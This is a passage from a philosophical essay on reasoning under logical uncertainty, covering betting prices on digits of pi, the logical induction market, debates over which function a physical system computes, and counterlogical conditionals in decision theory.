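The function t need not respect logic, and λ need not satisfy the laws of probability. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin show that such a model exists in general, and that stricter assumptions about the agent's rationality correspond to stricter conditions on t and λ.

A well-known experiment about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate, illustrates this. In it, 85 per cent of subjects ranked "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" as more likely than "Linda is a bank teller". Suppose that one subject gives the conjunction a probability of 1/2, "bank teller" 1/4 and "feminist" 3/4. An observer can model this subject using three states with ordinary probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. "Feminist" is true in the first two states, "bank teller" only in the second, and the conjunction in the second and third. This model follows the rules of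 probability but violates logic, because in the third state the conjunction is true and "bank teller" is false. Another model of the same subject follows logic but breaks the rules of probability, because it gives a set of two states a likelihood of 1/4 and one of its members a likelihood of 1/2.

Piermont and Zuazo-Garin prove that, within a large class of behaviour, bad logic alone can explain exactly what bad probabilistic reasoning alone can explain. So a person's prices can show that they have missed an implication, but not whether they misunderstood the statements or weighed them wrongly.

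The method can also distinguish poor reasoning from sound reasoning about the wrong rules. In one voting experiment, subjects tried to match the colour of a hidden ball, red or blue, by majority vote with two computers. Both computers always voted red if the ball was red, and each voted blue with a known probability if it was blue. A subject's vote could therefore decide the outcome only if the ball was blue, so voting blue could do no harm. After 40 rounds, 80 per cent of subjects had still not settled on always voting blue. An observer can model such a subject as perfectly rational but unaware of one rule, "if my vote decides, the ball is blue". Under slightly stronger assumptions about rationality, the observer can work out which rules a person has understood by collecting the statements they assign probability 1.

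This requires the observer to know the agent's probability for every relevant statement, and to be sure that the agent chooses between tickets only by how likely they seem to pay. A pair of prices in the right order also doesn't show that the bettor sees an implication. Somebody who can see steam might pay more for "the water is boiling" than for "the water is above 150 degrees" without knowing at what temperature water boils. In mathematics, everyone fails this test. People who price the axioms and the definition of pi at $1, and the claim that a remote digit of pi is even at 50 cents, have missed an implication, but they don't seem to have made a mistake.

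### Loosening the requirement

In 1967, Ian Hacking responded by replacing logical possibility with what is possible for a particular person at a particular time. Roughly, a sentence is possible for people who do not know it to be false, and they can know some premises without knowing what follows from them. A bettor then only has to avoid bets that lose in every case still possible for them. Before calculating the digit, they can therefore price bets on "even" and "odd" at 50 cents each. Once they have proved that A implies B, a bet on B must cost at least as much as a bet on A. Garrabrant and colleagues object that proposals of this kind leave open what the prices should be before there is a proof. A bettor who prices "the digit is a 7" at 95 cents for no reason breaks no rule, as long as they adjust the other nine prices to match.

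Daniel Garber proposed in 1983 to add new basic sentences of the form "A entails B" to the language. The bettor must still get "and", "or" and "not" right but may be unsure of the new sentences, except that anybody certain of both A and "A entails B" must also be certain of B. Garber wanted to explain how an old observation can support a new theory. Astronomers had long known about the odd motion of Mercury's perihelion when Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for it. On Garber's view, their confidence in the theory rose because they learned of the entailment. The bettor can likewise price "the axioms entail that the digit is even" at 50 cents. But Garber's condition is a weak basis for saying that the new sentence is about entailment, because many other relations between A and B would also satisfy it.

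In work from 2004, Haim Gaifman has the bettor set prices for only a finite stock of sentences. The bettor has to respect an implication only if it has a proof that stays within the stock. Thinking harder enlarges the stock and may force the bettor to change some prices. This makes the demands on the bettor finite, but Elga and Rayo's chain argument still applies within the stock. If the stock contains every line of a long proof, the bettor cannot price the last line below the first.

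Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, trace the problem to Savage's challenge to represent uncertainty in a way that lets a person learn just by thinking or computing. They describe two existing kinds of reply. One relaxes the rules about which collections of events must have probabilities. The other uses I. J. Good's "Statistician's Stooge", an assistant who withholds part of the evidence. If the assistant doesn't say which position a digit of pi came from, 10 per cent is a coherent probability that the digit is 7. But a bettor who knows the position and still uses 10 per cent is ignoring some evidence.

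Their own proposal is to accept that uncertainty about mathematics is incoherent and to measure how incoherent it is. A rate of incoherence compares the loss that a bookmaker can force on a bettor with the size of the bets. In a simple version, the size of the bets is the total face value of the tickets. Suppose one bettor prices each of the ten possible digits at 10 cents, and another prices each at 50. A bookmaker who knows that the digit is a 7 can buy that ticket from the first bettor and gain 90 cents per dollar of face value, but can gain at most 50 cents per dollar from the second. This measure therefore rates the second bettor as less incoherent. That seems wrong, because a bookmaker who knows nothing about pi can sell the second bettor all ten tickets for $5 and pay out only $1, but can't guarantee a profit from the first. To judge the two bettors fairly, we have to consider how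 much the bookmaker had to compute.

### Prices that no efficient trader can exploit

In logical induction, Garrabrant and colleagues define a market in mathematical sentences that runs for infinitely many days. They require that no betting strategy that can be computed quickly enough can make unlimited money from the market. The definition has four parts.

The **deductive process** is a computable sequence of growing finite sets of sentences, D₁ ⊆ D₂ ⊆ D₃ and so on. Dₙ might contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters.

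On each day n, a computable function Pₙ gives every sentence a price between 0 and 1. The price of a sentence is the reasoner's degree of belief in it that day.

**Traders.** A trader is a program that produces a strategy for each day. The strategy sets how many tickets to buy or sell based on the prices up to and including that day's. One simple strategy compares the prices of φ and "not not φ", buys the cheaper and sells the more expensive. A trader is efficiently computable if it writes out its strategy for day n in time that grows no faster than some polynomial in n. The quantities it trades must also vary continuously with the prices, so that a tiny change in price cannot turn a purchase into a sale of the same size.

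**Plausible worlds.** A world here is any assignment of "true" or "false" to all the sentences. It is plausible on day n if it makes everything in Dₙ true and follows the usual rules for "and", "or" and "not". Until the deductive process reaches the digit, some plausible worlds make "the digit is even" false. Stalnaker could not supply such worlds. Because they are only lists of truth values, nobody has to settle what a robot would achieve by turning right in one of them.

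Let Tᵢ(P) be the tickets and cash that a trader gains or gives up on day i, and let W(…) be the value of its total holdings in a world W, where each ticket is worth $1 if its sentence is true there. The trader exploits the market if the set

{ W(T₁(P) + … + Tₙ(P)) : n is any day, W is any world plausible on day n }

has a lower bound but no upper bound. The trader risks a finite amount and stands to gain without limit. A market is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

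Suppose a market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one ticket a day. Until the deductive process announces the sentence, the tickets are worthless in some plausible worlds, so the trader could be down 50 cents for each day so far. After the announcement, every ticket is worth $1 in every plausible world, and the trader gains 50 cents a day forever. The trader exploits the market by making unlimited gains while risking only a limited loss. The bookmaker who has computed one digit of pi takes $1 from the bettor only once, which is not exploitation, so pricing "even" and "odd" at 50 cents each no longer counts as a mistake.

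Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor exists for every deductive process by describing an algorithm that sets the prices. On each day it goes through these steps:

1. It takes the first n traders from a list that includes every efficiently computable one.
2. It makes a copy of each trader for every whole-number budget b, and scales down the copy's trades so that it cannot lose more than b dollars in any plausible world.
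3. It adds all the copies together into one large trader, giving the copy of trader k with budget b a weight of 2^(−k−b).
4. It searches for prices at which the large trader's trades that day would gain at most 2^(−n) dollars in any world.

The last step looks circular, since the trades depend on the prices and the prices on the trades. Let V be a set of prices and T(V)(φ) the number of φ tickets that the large trader would buy at those prices, with sales counting as negative. Adjust each price by the rule

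new price of φ = max(0, min(1, V(φ) + T(V)(φ))).

The rule raises a ticket's price if the large trader would buy it and lowers the price if the trader would sell it. Because the trades vary continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees that the rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the large trader buys only tickets that already cost $1 and sells only tickets that cost nothing, so it cannot profit in any world. The algorithm then finds rational prices close enough to these that the large trader can gain at most $1/2 on the first day, $1/4 on the second, and so on, which limits its total gains to $1. If any single trader could exploit the market, the large trader could too, so no single trader can exploit it.

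### What the prices get right, and when

The sentences "the digit of pi at position A(n) is a 7" form a sequence, where A(n) grows so fast that nobody could compute the digit by day n. Such a sequence is pseudorandom with frequency 10 per cent if no selection rule available to the traders picks out an endless subsequence with a different long-run share of truths. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for any sequence with this property, the price of the nth sentence on day n tends to 10 cents. If the price kept falling well below that, a trader could buy at each dip while limiting the number of unsettled tickets it held. About one ticket in ten would eventually pay, and the profits would mount up. By the same reasoning, the price of "the digit is even" tends to 50 cents. The theorem does not establish that the digits of pi are this hard to predict, so applying it to pi requires assuming that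 they are. It does give a reason, which Hacking's proposal lacked, not to price a remote 7 at 95 cents for ever.

According to the result on provability, if an efficient program can write down a sequence of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n tends to $1 as n grows, however long the proofs are. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no single proof covers every input. The market comes to price "on input n the output is 0, 1 or 2" near $1 long before anybody could run the program on that input. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy might learn to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them. The separate prices of "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" also approach a total of $1, even while they don't indicate which output is right.

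Logical inductors can also have accurate beliefs about their own prices. Take a sequence of sentences of the form "today's price of φ is between 60 and 70 cents". The price of such a sentence tends to $1 if φ's price is clearly inside the range, and to $0 if it is clearly outside. Logical inductors also avoid paradox when a sentence refers to its own price. Suppose a sentence is true, and so worth $1, exactly when its own price on day n is below 80 cents, and is otherwise worth nothing. For a sequence of such sentences, the price on day n tends to 80 cents, so closely that no efficient trader can predict which side it will fall on. This is possible because traders' strategies must be continuous. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 80 cents would leave the market with no stable price.

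All these results concern what happens eventually along a sequence. If somebody sets every price to zero on day 23 only, the market is still a logical inductor. No computable function gives, for every theorem, a day after which the theorem's price is sure to be close to $1. The theory therefore cannot be used to judge the price of one digit on one day. Parikh similarly argues that a single question cannot be computationally hard, because some sound formal system has the right answer as an axiom and so proves it at once. This applies to a parity machine built for one position.

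### What the tickets are about

The algorithm's traders are subroutines, their money is a running total, and the prices don't lead to any action. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm does not even decide what to think about next. To treat its prices as beliefs in Ramsey's sense, we would have to build an agent that relies on them when it chooses what to do.

Something would still have to determine what that agent's beliefs are about. The algorithm receives only numbered labels for the basic sentences, along with announcements such as "number 92305 or number 19666 is true" and "number 8517 is false". A trader can profit from a gap between the prices of φ and "not not φ" without using the meaning of φ. If two subjects had the same pattern of logical relations and announcements, the algorithm would produce the same prices for both. Garrabrant and colleagues say that the labels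 could stand for bits in a webcam image instead of arithmetic. The prices concern pi because somebody connected the algorithm to a theorem prover for arithmetic and reads the labels accordingly. Putting prices on sentences does no more than Soysal's account of belief to explain where the sentences get their meanings.

Treating belief in a sentence as the expectation that its ticket will pay works tolerably well for digits of pi, since a finite calculation settles each one, but it fails for sentences that the axioms leave undecided. Peano arithmetic proves neither "Peano arithmetic is consistent" nor its negation, so a deductive process that lists its theorems will never list either, and neither ticket will ever pay. Somebody who cared only about payouts would give nothing for them. Yet in a logical inductor the two prices tend to a total of $1, and each stays strictly between $0 and $1 even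 in the limit. If the pair cost less, a trader could keep buying both, because in every plausible world one of them is worth $1. The definition counts this as profit, but the trader could never collect the money. A bookmaker could agree to exchange the pair for $1 in cash, which would give the total a practical meaning but would not help explain how the $1 is split between the two tickets.

Physical payouts cause a different problem even for sentences that a calculation can settle. Suppose that people trade "even" tickets on the parity machine's digit, and that the exchange pays out if the machine turns left. A trader who believes that the digit is even to degree p, and knows about the machine's 1 per cent fault rate, should pay up to

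0.99p + 0.01(1 − p) = 0.01 + 0.98p dollars.

Somebody certain that the digit is even should therefore pay up to 99 cents. If they then learn that a bug will make the program return "odd" at this position, the ticket is worth about 1 cent to them, although their belief about pi has not changed. The price reflects what traders expect the machine to report, so it tracks the truth only as far as they expect the report to be correct. An observer also cannot reliably infer a trader's belief about the digit from the price. A trader who pays 60 cents might be about 60 per cent sure that the digit is even and trust the machine, or be certain that it is even and think that the machine reports the wrong answer 40 per cent of the time.

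Logical induction defines the deductive process as a series of sets of sentences, so no fault can occur between a theorem and its announcement. If a real checker produced those sets, the market would treat its errors as true. Suppose the checker outputs "odd" for an even digit, and nothing else in the process ever bears on that digit. The price of "odd" then tends to $1. If the checker instead outputs "even" one day and "odd" another, no world makes both true, so from then on there are no plausible worlds and no trader can add to its gains. Because those gains stay bounded, no trader exploits the market, and every possible series of prices counts as a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues' theorems about what the prices get right assume a consistent theory, which a physical checker cannot guarantee.

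An obvious fix is to sell separate tickets on "the digit is even" and "the checker reports even". Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that one market could handle logical and empirical sentences together, and the prices in such a market could come to reflect how often the two tickets agree. But somebody still has to settle the first ticket, which in practice means consulting another physical device. Its output is useful only if the device computes the digits of pi, rather than some other function that differs at this position.

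## Which function a physical process computes

A calculator and a stone both go through a series of physical states. People trust the calculator because they take its states to stand for numbers and its changes of state to follow the steps of a calculation. They take it to implement an arithmetical function, where implementation is the relation between a physical process and the abstract function or program it computes. The parity machine's turn can depend on the parity of a digit only if some fact makes the machine implement the parity function rather than some other one. Philosophers disagree about what this fact could be, and some deny there is one.

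### Mapping physical states to abstract ones

Hilary Putnam proposed the simplest account in the 1960s. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* presents it, a physical system performs a computation C if two conditions hold:

- there is a mapping from the system's physical states to the states of C; and
- whenever C goes from state s₁ to state s₂, a system in a physical state that maps to s₁ then goes into one that maps to s₂.

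This simple mapping account covers calculators, but it also covers a stone that warms in the morning sun. Suppose the stone's temperature rises from T to T+1, T+2 and T+3. Let T and T+2 stand for 0, and let T+1 and T+3 stand for 1. The stone then goes through the sequence 0101, like a NOT gate whose output wire leads back to its input, so on this account the stone implements that circuit.

In 1988 Putnam turned this trick into a general argument against his own earlier view. He considered finite automata, which are abstract machines with a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. Hemmo and Shenker (2022), in *The Multiple-Computations Theorem and the Physics of Singling Out a Computation*, describe his example, and the reasoning goes roughly like this:

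1. A system implements an automaton over some period if a mapping makes its physical states match the automaton's states at every step.
2. Any group of physical states may stand for a single state of the automaton.
3. Between 12:00 and 12:07, some ordinary object passes through eight different physical states, S0 to S7.
4. Let S0, S2, S4 and S6 stand for 1 and the others for 0. The object has now gone through the sequence 10101010.
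5. Let S0 to S3 stand for 1 and the others for 0 instead. The same object, doing the same thing, has gone through 11110000.
6. This works for any sequence and any object, so every ordinary object implements every automaton that has no inputs or outputs.

The eight states must differ, because a state that occurred twice would have to stand for the same symbol both times. Objects that interact with their surroundings rarely return to exactly the same state, so this is easy to grant, and critics attack the second premise instead.

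John Searle reached a similar conclusion in 1992 by a less formal route. He assumed that an object runs a program if an observer can describe some of its events as having the program's structure. The wall behind him contained so many moving molecules, he thought, that some pattern in their movements must have the same structure as WordStar, a word-processing program of the time. He concluded that the wall was running WordStar and that a big enough wall would be running any program. Searle infers from the number of molecules that a matching pattern exists, whereas Putnam gives a method for constructing the mapping. Shagrir points out in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition* that if these claims are right, a human and a rock have the same functional organisation.

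Putnam's argument applies easily to the parity machine because the machine's program takes no input during the run, since its builders fixed the position in advance. A stone beside the robot passes through at least as many different states in that hour, and some mapping matches those states to the steps of the calculation. If the stone also computes the digit, then saying that the robot computes it doesn't explain why anyone should watch the robot instead of the stone.

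Putnam also considered objects with inputs and outputs. Suppose an object receives the string "111111" at 12:00 and prints "11" at 12:07, as a machine running a certain program would. We can use the same recipe to match the object's internal states to the program's steps, so anything that behaves as if it ran the program does run it. On this reasoning, the toy car that always turns left has run the program for pi whenever the digit is even. Putnam concluded that if having a mind is just having a certain functional organisation, then it is just being disposed to behave in certain ways.

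### What would have happened otherwise

David Chalmers and Jack Copeland replied in the mid-1990s that Putnam's mappings fit only what an object happened to do, whereas a program also determines what would happen from states that never occur. A NOT gate put into state 0 would go to state 1, but if somebody cooled the stone to temperature T in the evening, it might well get colder instead of warming to T+1. The stone therefore lacks the counterfactual transitions that the circuit requires, so the mapping does not count.

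Chalmers also required the physical system to have separate parts that correspond to the parts of the computation. A three-bit memory has eight possible states and a stone can take on eight temperatures, but only the memory has parts that correspond to single bits. An engineer can change one of those bits and leave the other two alone. The parity machine meets this requirement, because changing the contents of one memory cell halfway through the run would change the rest of the run as the program prescribes.

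The conditionals in this reply concern voltages and temperatures that could have been different. Checking them doesn't require imagining a different digit of pi, so the reply avoids counterlogicals.

Copeland also objected to the order of Putnam's steps. An engineer first decides which voltages stand for 0 and 1, then uses the machine to find out something new. Putnam starts with the finished computation and groups the physical states to match it, so whoever constructs the mapping does all the computing.

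### One circuit, two functions

These restrictions deal with stones and walls, but some circuits still compute more than one function. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021), in *The indeterminacy of computation*, describe a gate with two input wires and one output wire. Each wire carries either a low voltage (between 0.2 and 0.7 volts) or a high voltage (between 1.0 and 1.5 volts). The output is high only when both inputs are high. The table shows the gate's physical behaviour and then its truth table under each way of reading the voltages.

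| Physical inputs | Physical output | If high means 1 | If high means 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high, low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

The third column is the truth table for AND, because the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. The fourth is the truth table for OR, because the output is 1 when at least one input is. Both readings group similar voltages together, give each wire its own variable, and correctly predict what the gate would do with any input, so Chalmers's requirements don't rule out either one. Fresco and colleagues conclude that it is indeterminate which function the gate computes.

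The problem is common but not universal. A NOT gate turns low into high and high into low, so it remains a NOT gate if the labels are swapped. Fresco and colleagues call functions like this self-dual, and any circuit made only of self-dual parts is itself self-dual. Whether parity is self-dual depends on the number of inputs. A circuit that checks whether an odd number of its three inputs are 1 computes the same function after the swap, but a two-input version then checks whether its inputs are equal.

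Pruss (2020) observes that swapping the labels "one" and "zero" also turns an addition circuit into one for a different operation, which he calls "inv-add". For example, a circuit might add four-bit numbers and drop any carry beyond the fourth bit. Given 0010 and 0011, it produces 0101, so it has added 2 and 3 to get 5. If the labels are swapped and the circuit is left unchanged, the same voltages represent 1101, 1100 and 1010, so the circuit has turned 13 and 12 into 10, and its answer is even instead of odd. Under this labelling, it adds the two numbers, adds 1, and subtracts 16 if the result is 16 or more.

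### An agent with several computations

Hemmo and Shenker use the name "multiple-computations theorem" for a modest version of Putnam's result, in which some systems complex enough to compute at all implement more than one computation at once, even under restrictions like Chalmers's. They argue that this follows from statistical mechanics. At any moment a system has one exact physical state, or microstate, but that state can be partially described in infinitely many ways, for instance by the system's volume or its voltage. A computation consists of the way the microstate changes, plus a choice of which partial descriptions to call 0 and 1. Physics determines the changes, but nothing in the system makes one choice of labels the right one.

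This is a problem for anyone who identifies an agent with the computation it runs. If a brain runs several computations at once and a mind is a computation, the brain should have several whole minds, yet people seem to have only one each. Decision theory faces a similar problem. Suppose a robot moves forward when the gate in the table produces a high voltage. The robot makes the same movement whether we call this output the 1 of an AND function or the 0 of an OR function. But the choice affects which other systems count as running the same computation. Another robot might have a gate whose output is high whenever at least one input is high. We can call both gates OR gates by reading their voltages differently, or call one AND and the other OR by reading them the same way.

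Some philosophers hope that a system's surroundings can determine which function it computes. A laptop's user responds to the shapes on the screen and not to the laptop's gravitational pull, so perhaps the user's responses select the computation. Hemmo and Shenker reply that the user is also a physical system with infinitely many partial descriptions. Some of the user's properties are correlated with the laptop's electrical properties, and others with its mass. To say which correlation determines the computation, we would need to select one description of the user, and adding a further observer to select it would raise the same question about that observer.

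Their own proposal for stopping the regress is that one physical property of the observer's brain is identical to the observer's experience. This singles out one description, but it undermines the idea that an agent is a computation. On their view, something is a mental state because of the kind of physical state it is, and the computation is just a convenient way to describe it. The same kind of mental state could then not occur in physically different kinds of system.

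### Plus, quus and machines that break down

With the AND/OR gate, we know everything the gate does but can't decide what its voltages mean. In 1982, Saul Kripke raised a different problem, which arises even after we have fixed the meanings of the symbols. Suppose somebody has never added any number as large as 57. Kripke defines a function called quus, which gives the ordinary sum if both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. All the person's past answers fit both plus and quus. Kripke asks what makes it true that the person meant plus, and so should now answer "125" to 68 + 57.

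A machine's physical behaviour does not by itself establish that it embodies the rule for addition. Addition covers infinitely many pairs of numbers, but a machine can handle only numbers up to some size and will eventually wear out. Machines also break down. If a gear slips and an adding machine displays the wrong total, its behaviour still fits some other function perfectly, so calling the result a malfunction assumes that the machine was supposed to add.

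In *A New Problem for Naturalizing Logico-Mathematical Knowledge?*, Ramos-Díaz (2026) develops this argument using a simple device that the computer scientist Edward Stabler invented to answer Kripke. A wire carries electrical pulses from an entry point to an exit point. If three pulses go in, three come out, so Stabler says it computes the identity function, which returns whatever number it receives. Now suppose the wire can carry at most ten pulses and produces nothing if it receives more. Ramos-Díaz defines "quidentity" as a function that returns small numbers unchanged and 0 for larger ones. If quidentity switches to 0 just after ten, the wire is either a limited identity device or a flawless quidentity device. Inhabitants of another planet who regularly used quidentity might think the wire computes it well.

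Ramos-Díaz's general argument has four premises:

1. Physical devices realise mathematical rules.
2. If everything is physical, they do so solely because of their physical properties.
3. Nothing can realise two incompatible rules at the same time and in the same respect.
4. Physical properties alone never rule out every incompatible rule.

If the first two premises hold, the fourth implies that a device realises incompatible rules, which the third forbids. Ramos-Díaz concludes that a device's physical properties alone don't make it realise a rule. The problem is meant to be about what is true of the wire, not just what we can find out about it.

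Stabler proposed that a device computes a function if physical laws guarantee that it would produce the right outputs, provided that it operated normally for long enough. The philosopher Jeff Buechner, drawing on Kripke, objected that this is circular, because what counts as normal depends on which function the device computes. Passing on eleven pulses is normal for an identity device but a fault in a quidentity device. We could avoid the word "normal" by saying that a thicker wire would have carried eleven pulses, but that physical fact doesn't establish that we should judge this wire by what a thicker one would do.

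The fourth premise therefore seems right, at least about which outputs would be correct. The third is less secure. The gate can realise AND under one labelling and OR under another without contradiction. Similarly, the wire can be a limited identity device by one standard and a perfect quidentity device by another. Ramos-Díaz replies that the two rules support contradictory conditionals about what would happen with eleven pulses. But the rules differ about what the wire should do with them, and everyone agrees that it would in fact produce nothing. Ramos-Díaz also infers that human reasoning goes beyond anything physical, because people clearly do follow definite rules. But Kripke's original puzzle was about whether people follow definite rules, so this inference assumes an answer to it.

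Some of these rival functions are harmless for the parity machine. A function that differs from parity only at positions too remote for the robot to reach still gives the right answer about the builders' digit. The rivals that matter are those under which a breakdown at this position counts as the correct result.

### Four ways to settle the function

On a causal account such as Chalmers's, the function a system computes is part of its causal structure. This rules out the claim that the stone runs the program for pi, and it means that what a system computes doesn't depend on anybody's interests. But the account doesn't settle whether a device computes AND or OR, and it has trouble with errors. If a computer malfunctions while computing f, its causal structure is that of some other function g, so on this account it has computed g successfully. The account also implies that every physical object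 computes something, because everything has some causal structure. Chalmers accepts this, though it means that computers and hurricanes compute in the same sense.

Stricter physical requirements can create new problems. Joe Dewhurst identifies a gate's function with its actual voltages, which removes the choice of labels. Fresco and colleagues object that an electrical AND gate and a hydraulic one would then compute different functions, as would two electrical gates with different voltage ranges. Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini's alternative, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the robust mapping account, requires that knowing the exact physical state tell us no more about the rest of the computation than knowing the abstract state does. The warming stone fails because we can tell from its temperature whether the current 0 is the first or the second. The AND/OR gate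 passes under both labellings because swapping the labels doesn't change the amount of information.

Semantic accounts also require the physical states to represent something. If a high voltage represents "true", the gate computes AND, and if it represents "false", the gate computes OR. This picks out a single function, but we then need a theory of representation, and we wanted to know what the gate computes partly to explain what its states represent. If the parity machine's stored bit is about pi because the machine computes digits of pi, we can't also say that the machine computes digits of pi because the bit is about pi. Another objection is that computability theory does not seem to need representations.

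A third approach appeals to purpose. On Piccinini's mechanistic account, a computing system is a mechanism whose parts have the function of processing certain states according to a rule. This allows for miscomputation, since a calculator that shows the wrong sum still has the function of adding, just as a heart that stops beating still has the function of pumping blood. But an artefact's purpose usually comes from its designer, and Kripke thought that the designer's intentions partly determine which function a machine computes. If so, the machine's function depends on what the designer meant, and Kripke's puzzle applies to the designer too. An exact copy of the parity machine that came together by accident would have no designer and, on this approach, might compute nothing. Purposes can also fail to determine the labels, since a gate that opens a door at the right moments serves its purpose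 under either reading.

The remaining option is to accept that the function a system computes depends on how people interpret it. Egan, in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, discusses a system connected to two sensors and a mechanical arm. We would call the system an OR gate in a set-up where the arm moves if either sensor is active, and an AND gate in one where the arm moves only if both are. Egan regards the content of a system's states as a gloss that theorists add for their own purposes. Shagrir replies that if content helps to determine the computation, then the computation is partly a gloss as well. That may be acceptable for a gate in a laboratory, but it is much harder to accept for a whole mind, because the computations in the interpreters' own minds would also depend on interpretation.

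Fresco and colleagues don't think indeterminacy needs to be eliminated. They suggest that one brain structure might do several jobs, each using a different function that the structure computes. A scientist who wants to know which function explains an animal's behaviour should therefore look at the neighbouring structures. This is sensible advice, and it implies that the question of which function a structure computes has a clearer answer once we say what we want to explain.

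### Two calculators with opposite signs

The philosopher William MacAskill used this indeterminacy to attack Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory, in which a decision is the output of a function. The theory treats all implementations of a function as having the same output for logical reasons (Levinstein and Soares, *Cheating Death in Damascus*), so there must be a fact about which physical processes implement the same function. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), MacAskill imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that is identical except that it shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. For 2 + 2, the ordinary calculator displays "4" and the foreign one displays "–4".

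The two calculators run different algorithms if the minus sign means the same in both countries, because the foreign one then works out the sum and reverses its sign. If a minus sign abroad marks a positive number, they run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks there are just two physical processes here and no deeper fact about whether their algorithms are the same. He adds that looser standards for counting algorithms as the same lead to absurd results. If some process in the American economy happened to match an agent's algorithm, an agent following the theory would choose as if its decision also determined what happened in the economy.

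Abram Demski replied in a comment on the essay that we need facts about which computations are running for other reasons anyway. For example, anyone who thinks that suffering depends on computation needs them to say whether an organism is suffering. This is a fair point against people who share that view of the mind, but it doesn't supply the facts. Demski agreed that a successful account must not link an agent's choice to the economy in this way.

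Another reply is that the calculators don't have to run the same algorithm, as long as one can be translated into the other. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) develops this idea. Let a be a reversible relabelling of inputs and b a reversible relabelling of outputs. Functions f and g are isomorphic if

g(a(x)) = b(f(x)) for every input x.

For the calculators, a leaves the inputs unchanged and b reverses the sign of the output. Someone who knows that the ordinary calculator will display "4" can work out that the foreign one will display "–4", regardless of what the minus sign means in the foreign notation. The essay proposes that agents should act only on isomorphisms they can construct, test and use to get a better result. Nobody has found an isomorphism that links a person's brain to the economy, so an agent can ignore the possibility of one.

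These practical conditions are needed because requiring only an isomorphism rules out little more than Putnam's mappings do. A parity machine built for one position has one input and one output, and so does the toy car, so the two are isomorphic. Using a thousand positions rules out the toy car, which always gives the same output. But if exactly 500 of the digits are even, some reordering of the positions makes the function of a working parity machine match that of a device that turns left at the first 500 positions and right at the rest. Writing down that reordering, however, requires already knowing which digits are even.

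A commenter on *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, a 2026 post that renews MacAskill's objection, proposes treating two programs as the same if knowing one's output helps you work out the other's. The calculators pass this test, as do two copies of a program written in languages that differ only in having capital and small letters swapped. The device with the reshuffled positions fails. The stone beside the parity machine also fails because, as Copeland complained, you have to run the program before you can match the stone's states to its steps.

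This reply seems the most useful for somebody who wants to learn from a machine, but it makes sameness depend on what a particular reasoner can already compute. The commenter admits that the test works only for programs hard enough to run that a shortcut is worth having. The test also doesn't provide the objective fact that MacAskill asked for. A commenter on *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* notes that functional decision theory still lacks a way to determine which function an arbitrary physical structure implements.

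### Does the parity machine compute parity badly?

We could say that the parity machine computes parity with a 1 per cent error rate, or that it computes some other function without any errors. Write 0 for an even digit and 1 for an odd one. Let e be 1 on runs where a hardware fault reverses the turn and 0 on all others, and write 0 for a left turn and 1 for a right turn. On every run,

turn = parity + e (counting 1 + 1 as 0).

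As a function of both the position and the state of the hardware, this formula fits the machine's behaviour perfectly.

A perfect fit is harder to find if the position is the only input. Suppose the faults are random and the builders run the machine repeatedly at the same position. It will turn left on most runs and right on a few, or the other way round. A function has only one output for each input, so no function of the position alone fits all the runs. The natural description is then parity with occasional errors, and the builders can tell that something has gone wrong by repeating the run.

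Now suppose that the faults are systematic. For example, a circuit might overheat at one position in a hundred because the calculation there takes unusually long, so that the machine makes the same wrong turn every time. A single function g then fits every run, agreeing with parity at 99 per cent of positions and giving the opposite answer at the rest. On a causal account, the machine computes g well, whereas on a mechanistic account it computes parity badly, because its builders wanted a parity machine. Inspecting the circuits could show that heat causes the wrong turns, but a machine designed to compute g might use heat in the same way, so the wrong turns are errors only because of the builders' purpose.

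An observer can use the machine to learn whether a digit is even without settling which function it computes. Once the observer decides that a left turn stands for "even", how often the machine's turns match the digits is a matter of fact. A machine that turned the wrong way 99 times in 100 would be as informative as one that turned the right way 99 times in 100, provided the observer knew its record and could reverse its answers. A machine that was wrong half the time, with no pattern to its errors, would be useless to the observer, whatever its builders had meant it to compute.

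## How a physical event can depend on a mathematical fact

The engineer who says that the parity machine turned left because the digit is even would accept that the robot would have turned right if the digit had been odd, but would not accept the same about the toy car. If counterlogicals like this could be true of one machine and false of another, we could use them to explain what it is for a turn to depend on a digit. However, the standard theory of conditionals does not allow their truth to differ between machines.

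### Why the standard theory makes every counterlogical true

According to the standard theory, which comes from Stalnaker and Lewis, B would be true if A were true when, among the possible worlds where A is true, B is true in those most like our own. No possible world has an odd digit at the builders' position, so none has an odd digit and a robot that fails to turn right. The engineer's conditional is therefore true. But the same reasoning makes "had the digit been odd, the robot would have turned left" true, as well as "had the digit been odd, the toy car would have turned right".

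The philosopher Timothy Williamson, in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*, defends this verdict for all conditionals with an impossible antecedent (the "if" part). He argues that it is not a quirk of either man's theory. |A| denotes the set of possible worlds where A is true.

1. Whether "if A were so, B would be so" is true depends only on |A| and on which worlds in |A| are also in |B|.
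2. If A is impossible, |A| is empty and has no worlds in common with |B|, whatever B is. All conditionals with impossible antecedents therefore have the same truth value.
3. "If A were so, A would be so" is always true, even when A is impossible.
4. So every conditional with an impossible antecedent is true.

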